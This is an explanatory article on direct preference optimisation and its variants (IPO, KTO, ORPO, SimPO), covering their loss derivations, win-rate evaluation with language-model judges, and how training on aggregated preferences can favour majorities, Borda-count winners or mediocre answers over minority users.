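# Direct preference alignment methods and whether their gains hold across demographic groups and languages

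## How a model is trained on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference alignment methods adjust a language model to bring its answers closer to what people say they want. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on such pairs to score answers, then trained the language model to score well on it. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It replaced a delicate reinforcement learning procedure with something close to ordinary classification.

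Researchers usually report the benefit of direct preference alignment as one number, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer is judged better than a competing answer. This number can rise even if the model gets no better, or gets worse, for some users or in some languages. Whether that happens depends in large part on what the training loss rewards and whose choices make up the training data.

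### The three stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi$.

DPO simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that hired contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model, called the policy, wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no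 human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to produce answers that scored higher.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. But the last stage of InstructGPT's training, reinforcement learning, takes a lot of compute and is hard to get right. It needs several large models at once, and the model being trained has to keep generating text throughout.

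### From a reward to a loss on the policy

DPO starts from the same two ingredients as RLHF, a model of how people choose and an objective for the policy. The model of choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

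Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response with a reward higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one with a reward higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these probabilities, and the derivation depends on this property.

The objective is to earn a high reward without straying far from a frozen starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

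$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The objective includes the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because an unpenalised policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

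This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $\beta$ and collect the terms, and for a given prompt it becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the ideal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta = 1$, if one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, its odds against that answer are multiplied by 2.7; with $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000.

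The trouble is $Z(x)$, the partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. What remains is a statement about preferences in which no separate reward appears. Asking for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable gives the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

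$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

averaged over all pairs. The quantity $\hat r(y)$, or $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for short, is the implicit reward. The policy is its own reward model, up to a constant for each prompt.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with both changes weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the two answers. This weight is large when the policy ranks the two answers in the wrong order and shrinks once the order is right. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

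In an invented example, a user asks how to get coffee out of a wool jumper. The preferred answer recommends cold water, and the rejected one recommends bleach. Their log-probabilities under the reference model are −42 and −40, so the rejected answer is initially about seven times as likely as the preferred one. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0, the loss is 0.693 and the sigmoid in the gradient weight is 0.5. Suppose training moves the log-probabilities to −40 and −45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.5, a gap of 0.7. The loss falls to 0.403 and the sigmoid to 0.33, so the pair still affects training but with less weight.

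If the log-probabilities move to −45 and −53 instead, the loss is lower still, at 0.313, although the good answer is now twenty times less likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even as both lose probability to answers that nobody compared. If training stops early, at −41.5 and −40.5, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy would still write the bleach answer more often than the cold-water one.

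*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) examined training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the model still gave the rejected answer a higher probability per token (a token is a word or part of one).

### Four variations

Many later methods alter one part of this recipe. Four of them recur in the research literature.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, and log-odds stretch enormously near certainty. Going from a 98% to a 99% chance of winning counts for as much as going from 50% to about 67%. At 100% the reward gap has to be infinite, and then no value of $\beta$ holds the policy to the reference model.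 This is less exotic than it sounds. If four people in five prefer an answer and the data contain three comparisons, all three will agree about half the time, and the data then look unanimous. IPO maximises the plain probability of winning instead, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

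Here $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$. The first term is the policy's preference margin, the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. IPO trains the policy to raise this margin a fixed amount above the reference model's and no further. Their evidence for the fix comes from toy problems with three or four possible answers, in which DPO produced extreme policies at every setting of $\tau$ and IPO did not.

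*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach IPO's fixed target and still rank a pair incorrectly if the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough. In the jumper example, the reference margin is −2. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target shift is 5, so the policy ends at +3 and ranks the pair correctly. With $\tau = 0.5$, the shift is only 1, so the policy ends at −1 and ranks the pair incorrectly with a loss of zero.

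KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, gives up the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, ask only whether an answer was good or bad, the sort of signal a thumbs-up button collects. They borrow from prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Write $\rho$ for the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer and $z_0$ for an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. Then

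$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\big] & \text{for a bad one}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to balance the two kinds of label. A crude increase in a good answer's probability also raises $z_0$ and earns nothing, so the policy has to find what is specific to good answers. The curve flattens at both ends, and examples that the policy finds very easy or very hard therefore drop out of training. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as protection against mislabelled data, and concede that it can also discard examples that are hard and necessary. They report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one 7-billion-parameter model they could throw away up to 90% of the good examples and still outperform DPO.

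With odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), the reference model goes, and so does the separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began from an awkward observation: when they fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers only, the probability of the *rejected* answers rose alongside. Imitation teaches the general manner of an answer and contains no penalty for the bad version. So they added one:

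$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answer, and $P$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Imitation and preference training happen in a single run.

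SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, also does without a reference model, but keeps supervised fine-tuning as a first step. Its premise is that the reward in training should be the quantity that governs generation, which Meng and colleagues take to be roughly the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

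$|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward has to exceed the other answer's. In this formula $\beta$ only scales the reward, since there is no reference model to keep the policy close to. Dividing by length mattered most. Without it the models wrote long, repetitive text, and one model's score on the paper's main test fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

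### What goes when the reward model goes

DPO needs no reward model and no text generation during training, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and steadier to train. It still needs the reference model, which SimPO drops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that this saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters. Measured savings look more modest. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less running time and 10% less memory per processor than a standard DPO implementation, though they add that a more careful DPO implementation could match the memory figure. The *Guide* also warns that a policy trained without a reference model is freer to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but accept that it could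 happen.

Training without a separate reward model is simpler, but developers lose several uses for that model. They can run a reward model on answers that no annotator saw and compare its scores across topics or kinds of user, to find out what it has learned before any policy trains on it. They can also use it to pick the best of several candidate answers and to train the policy on prompts without labels, as in the last stage of InstructGPT, which used 31,000 such prompts. A DPO model contains an implicit reward, which anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute for a new answer. But this reward is learned together with the policy, so developers can't use it to check beforehand what the policy will learn. It also can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

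Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses a regularizing effect that RLHF gets by accident from its reward model. When one response wins every recorded comparison with another, fitting the data perfectly would require infinite rewards. In practice the reward model underfits the data and its rewards stay finite, which keeps the RLHF policy close to the reference model.

Methods whose training loss needs no reward model often still use one to prepare the training data. In half of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, then used an existing ranking model, PairRM, to choose the best and worst as a preference pair. They got markedly better results by replacing PairRM with a stronger reward model, which they used for their best model.

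Researchers still dispute whether DPO gives up quality compared with full RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues found that it performed as well or better on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two later studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues (both 2024), in which RLHF with properly tuned PPO could outperform DPO. These findings suggest that much of DPO's early advantage was its ease of use.

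That ease led developers to adopt DPO. The Zephyr models, early open assistants built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and by 2024 Meng and colleagues described its practical adoption as widespread. Researchers are still studying its foundations, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out which approximations DPO shares with RLHF. Continued study does not establish that any particular developer trains its current models with DPO, and developers do not always disclose enough to tell. For example, Meng and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral without knowing whether those had been through supervised fine-tuning alone or a full RLHF pipeline.

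### Win rates and their judges

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on win rates. Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the judge picks the tested model's answer. The judge is usually another language model, because human judging is slow and expensive.

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters on DPO and PPO summaries of forum posts. GPT-4 agreed with the raters 67% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65%). But GPT-4's preference depended on the wording of the prompt. Human raters preferred the DPO summary in 58% of cases. GPT-4 preferred it in 54% when the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise, but in 47% when the prompt left out conciseness, which put PPO ahead. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favors longer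 and more repetitive summaries than people do.

Length is the best-documented bias of this kind. AlpacaEval 2, a common test, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, which can reverse a ranking. On one Mistral model, a variant named CPO had a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% to 26.8%).

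Meng and colleagues compared the main methods on both measures. Their results date from 2024 and the models are small and old by 2026 standards, but few comparisons test all five losses in the same set-up. The length-controlled win rates below are in per cent. Before preference training, the "base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on open data, while the "instruct" models had already been tuned by their developers.

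| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

In Meng and colleagues' comparison, every method improves on its starting model, and plain DPO beats every alternative except their own. That result deserves some suspicion, because each of the three papers discussed here reports its own method ahead of DPO, and the rankings of the other methods do not carry over from one paper to the next. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, replacing DPO with their method, KTO, raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5, while ORPO fell below the starting model. In Hong and colleagues'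 experiments, their method, ORPO, brought the small model Phi-2 to 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2, against 0.78% for DPO, and their attempt to run DPO on Llama 2 produced output they could not evaluate. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every rival method thoroughly, and there is no reason to doubt it. Still, the choice of task, starting model and settings seems to matter about as much as the choice of loss.

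Win rates also carry over poorly from one judge to another. The best SimPO model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, SimPO training moved the Gemma model from 36th place to 25th. That is a solid gain for a small model, but much smaller than the AlpacaEval 2 result suggests.

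### Who is inside the average

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The group included 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, and the prompts were mostly in English. Labellers who had produced no training data liked the results about as much as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues called that check preliminary and left open how the models would serve broader groups of users or handle prompts on which people disagree.

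The mathematics doesn't represent such groups. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explicitly define the preference probability as an average over people, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to the other. The DPO loss takes in a prompt and two answers, with no variable for who chose between them, so it treats a dataset in which two communities want opposite things the same as one in which everybody is slightly undecided. None of the four variations adds that variable.

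Evaluation then averages a second time, over prompts. The preferences may also come from people only indirectly. When Meng and colleagues used DPO to raise the Llama 3 instruct model's score from 26.0% to 40.3%, a language model had written both answers in every training pair, PairRM had picked the winner, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the result. Human choices entered only through what those models had learned from people earlier. A 14-point rise on 805 prompts, scored by one judge, is as consistent with a large gain for some users and a loss for the rest as it is with an equal gain for everyone.

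## What direct training learns when people disagree

People's disagreements enter DPO training only as conflicting labels. Take one prompt with two answers, where 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B. If $h$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B, the loss averaged over annotators is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(h) - 0.3\log\sigma(-h)$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(h) = 0.7$, so $h = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The gap is also $\beta$ times the change in the log odds of A over B since the start of training. A policy free to take any shape therefore ends at

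$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right) = \ln\frac{7}{3}$$

The odds of A over B grow 2.33-fold with $\beta = 1$ and about 4,780-fold with $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the same labels produce a policy that writes A 70% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.98% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The larger shift is 8.5 in log odds, which is not unusual for a long text; the shift in the jumper example was 7. Real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, but it moves the policy toward these values.

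Even $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 70/30 split only because the reference model produced both responses equally often. If it had produced A 10% of the time, the trained policy would produce A 21% of the time.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model almost completely ignores a minority's preference. They analyse RLHF, but the arithmetic above applies to both RLHF and DPO because the two methods aim at the same ideal policy. In their example, 51% of annotators prefer one answer, and a policy that maximises reward with no penalty gives that answer every time because its reward is slightly higher.

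The KL penalty softens this. If the reference model favors neither response and $\beta = 0.1$, a 51/49 split in people's preferences becomes a 60/40 split in the trained model's outputs. At $\beta = 0.01$ it becomes 98/2. Near-ties therefore survive at moderate values of $\beta$, but a 70/30 split at 0.1 leaves the minority response with almost no probability.

Xiao and colleagues argue that such skew persists even when the reward model represents the annotators perfectly, because the penalty ties the policy to a reference model with its own biases. Other researchers had blamed poor reward models. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi$, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its answers. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives 70/30 whatever the starting point. They trained two models with PPO and measured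 the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on the smaller OPT-1.3B. Some fall was expected because their objective targets essentially this divergence, and a good deal of mismatch remains.

Matching the split isn't obviously better than always giving the majority's answer. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, a model that always answers A gives 70% of users the answer they prefer, while one that samples A and B in proportion does so for only 58% on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The case against always answering A is stronger when the same people make up the 30% on prompt after prompt, because they then never get the answer they prefer.

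IPO, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that is sometimes taken as the cure for overconfidence, protects against it mostly when annotators nearly all agree, and much less when there is a sizeable minority. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, IPO's average squared loss is lowest when the log odds of A have moved by $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. For the 70/30 split and $\tau = 0.1$, that is a shift of 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, whereas DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies them by 4,780. Most of this difference is a matter of scale, since DPO with $\beta = 0.4$ multiplies the odds by only 8.3. At 99% agreement, however, DPO with $\beta = 0.4$ multiplies the odds by about 97,500, and IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ multiplies them by 134.

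### User types and the Borda count

With two answers, the majority's favourite wins under either method, but it is less clear what winning should mean when there are three or more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) models the population as a set of user types, each with its own reward function and making choices according to the Bradley-Terry model. The goal is a single policy that maximises the average reward across users minus the usual KL penalty.

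Shirali and colleagues have a technical reason for choosing the average. Adding a constant to all the rewards of one type of user doesn't change that type's choices, so the constant can't be determined from the data. It doesn't affect which answer has the highest average reward, but it can change which type looks worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this ambiguity, and they weight every user equally. They concede that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might put disadvantaged people first.

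DPO doesn't maximise this average. Its derivation assumes that the population as a whole follows a single Bradley-Terry model, which a mixture of Bradley-Terry types generally does not. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types and three answers, which type A values at 6, 1 and 4 and type B at 3, 9 and 4. Across the population, the first answer beats the third 57.5% of the time and the second beats the third 52.0% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model the log odds of such comparisons add up, so the first answer should beat the second 55.5% of the time, but it does so only 49.8% of the time. No single set of rewards fits all three percentages, so DPO can only find the closest fit.

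Shirali and colleagues, building on a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, identify what the closest fit preserves. An answer's normalised Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the answers in the dataset. (The name comes from a voting rule that scores each candidate by the rivals it beats.) Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of those answers and $\hat r$ the implicit reward. Setting the gradient of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

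$$\sum_{y'}\mathcal{D}(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, DPO therefore ranks answers by Borda count. The ranked quantity is $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which measures how much training has raised each answer's probability. This ranking matches the ranking by the policy's own probabilities only if the reference model is uniform. IPO uses the Borda count directly as its objective. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite this as a case where designers who mean to stay neutral build in a particular voting rule.

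Shirali and colleagues use summary length to show how the Borda order can differ from the average. In their example, three types of people are equally common. Type A strongly favours long summaries, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C mildly favours medium-length ones.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
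| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Between short and medium, type B picks short 95% of the time and the other two types each pick it 27% of the time, for an average of 49.7%. Type B's preference is three times as strong as theirs, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the extra strength has little effect on the average. If the population had followed a single Bradley-Terry model with the average rewards, short would have won 58% of the time.

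Shirali and colleagues call this effect mediocrity promotion, though in this example DPO favors medium summaries only slightly. It mainly fails to capture how strong people's preferences are. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model, DPO makes a medium summary only 14% more likely than a short one, whereas the ideal policy makes a short one 28 times as likely as a medium one.

In this model, the "strength" of a preference means how consistently a person chooses one answer over another. If two answers have rewards of 4 and 0, the person picks the one with the higher reward 98% of the time. Averaging rewards therefore gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. Comparisons alone can't show whether consistency measures how much an answer matters to a person.

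### The answers that annotators happened to see

Another drawback of the Borda count is that it depends on which alternatives are in the dataset and how often they appear. In the example with rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for type A and 3, 9 and 4 for type B, the second answer has the highest average reward, at 5 against 4.5 and 4. If the first two answers appear equally often and the third makes up 2% of the data, DPO ranks the second answer above the first. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the order flips, even though no one's preferences have changed and the third answer is not the best on either measure. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because the flip occurs even in the limit of infinite data.

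The order also depends on how noisily people choose. If all three answers are equally common in the data, DPO ranks the first answer above the second. If every reward gap is then halved, so that both types choose less reliably, DPO ranks the second above the first, even though the order of the average rewards stays the same.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" (A) to "not at all likely" (D). Republicans made up 45% of the sample, Democrats 48%, and people with no stated leaning 7%. The researchers estimated each group's rewards from its answers. With all options sampled equally, the Borda count ranked C first, although it was each group's second or third choice. D had the highest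 average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the Borda winner.

They chose that question as an illustration, so the wider count is more informative. Changing how the options were sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and the top option in 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 0.23 of the sampling probability was enough. Survey options also differ greatly from chatbot answers, and the group rewards depend on an assumed model of choice. But when developers pick the models that write the answers, they decide what annotators compare, and few would think of that as a decision about whose preferences count.

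### Why more anonymous labels do not help

Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of choice, no method can learn average reward from anonymous data, or even rank responses by it. The 70/30 example shows why. In a uniform population, everybody favours A by a reward gap of 0.85 and chooses it 70% of the time. In a divided population, 80% of people favour A by 1.95 and choose it 87.5% of the time, while the other 20% favour B by 10 and almost never choose A. A's overall share is 70% in both, but the average reward favours A by 0.85 in the uniform population and B by 0.44 in the divided one.

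If each annotator labels only one pair, anonymously, both populations produce the same data, with A chosen 70% of the time. More labels of this kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not help tell the two populations apart.

Two labels from the same person make the populations distinguishable. Suppose that each person chooses between A and B twice, independently. In the uniform population 49% choose A both times, and in the divided one 61% do. Shirali and colleagues use this signal to correct DPO. If the reward gap between two answers has average $m$ and variance $V$ across users, the share of the population that prefers the first is approximately

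$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

DPO keeps only the first term. The corrected version adds the second, and replaces $m$ with the policy's own implicit reward gap. It estimates $V$ from the chance $J$ that the same person would prefer the first answer on two occasions and the chance $p$ of preferring it on one:

$$V \approx \frac{J - p^2}{\sigma'(m)^2}$$

The developer trains a separate model to predict how two labels from the same annotator are related, using whatever pairs that annotator saw, and then applies it to two copies of the same pair. This way, nobody has to label the same pair twice. The developer only has to know which labels came from the same annotator, not the annotator's age, nationality or name.

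The correction works best when people disagree moderately. For the divided population above, the formula gives a variance of about 2 when the true value is about 23, because strong preferences flatten out here too. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible answers and three user types. Plain DPO concentrated on a compromise in the middle, while the ideal policy preferred answers on either side. The correction at its theoretical strength made the policy prefer those answers, and a stronger correction increased that preference.

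### Consistency against sample efficiency

An exact method exists if one member of every user type labels each pair and the types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues discard every pair on which the types disagree and train on the rest using the DPO loss, with the implicit reward gap multiplied by the number of types. This works because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone picks the first answer rather than everyone picking the second are the product of the individual odds, which equals the exponential of the summed reward gaps. In the summary example, the three types agree on short against medium in 9.4% of cases, and when they agree, they pick short 2.72 times as often as medium. The logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which is three times the average reward gap of 0.33.

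The method is consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the ideal policy, but it would discard nine in ten of the short-medium comparisons and 98% of the short-long ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this direct kind ignores each pair on which anyone dissents, and these are the pairs that show how people differ.

Shirali and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-3-8B, using chatbot answers relabelled by three invented user types who cared only about length. DPO trained on anonymous labels ranked answers in agreement with the average reward in 67.4% of test cases, and the consistent loss raised this to 71.7%. The same change raised a separate reward model from 89.6% to 93.9%. The experiment didn't account for the data the method would normally discard, because the researchers resampled the three types' labels for each pair until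 all three agreed. The 4.3-point gain is also small compared with the 22-point gap between DPO and the reward model.

A developer can keep all the data by training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, relabeling the pairs with the average, and running DPO on the result. This method is consistent and efficient if the developer can learn each type's rewards, which usually requires knowing who belongs to which type. Recovering hidden types from anonymous labels takes further assumptions. The method also needs a separate reward model for each type, although DPO was meant to remove the need for a reward model.

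Ordinary RLHF has most of the same problems. A single reward model fitted to the same labels satisfies the same equation as DPO's implicit reward, so it also ranks answers by Borda count and depends on which answers were in the data. The limits on anonymous data also apply to RLHF because they depend on what the labels contain. Only the conflict between consistency and efficiency is specific to direct losses.

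### How much average utility can be lost

A wrong ranking can do almost no harm or a great deal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this harm in *Distortion of AI Alignment* with a concept from voting theory. In their model, every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means that users may get, on average, only a third of the utility they could have had.

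People choose by the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness $\kappa$, so that someone with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\kappa)$. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for this sharpness, which is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.) When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

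If people prefer the best possible answer to the worst 99% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34. Their proof uses an example with one special answer among many. Suppose 19% of people have utility 1 for the special answer and 0 for the rest, while 81% have utility 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for the rest. At this value of $\kappa$, every comparison splits 50/50, so no method can identify the special answer from the comparisons, even though its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other.

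An existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the bound. It trains a policy that no permitted rival beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, their distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 5.5 at $\kappa = 4.6$. In the same setting, it is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large. Gölz and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to its votes, so its top-ranked system could in principle be worse for the average user than a lower-ranked one, by a similar factor.

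With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. An example with three answers shows how. Most people like answer $c$ best and get a little utility, $1/\kappa$, from $a$. A tiny minority likes only $b$. Nearly every comparison in the data involves $c$, and $c$ usually wins, but the minority's votes give $b$ slightly more wins against $c$ than $a$ gets. So $b$ receives a higher reward than $a$. The reference model hardly ever produces $c$, and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from producing it much more often. The policy therefore favors $b$, which has a higher reward than $a$ even though almost nobody wants it. At $\kappa = 4.6$, a minority of 4% is enough to cause this, and users get about a fifth of the available utility. At $\kappa = 10$, the loss can exceed 500-fold, but only in a population that picks the worst answer over the best in fewer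 than one in 20,000 comparisons.

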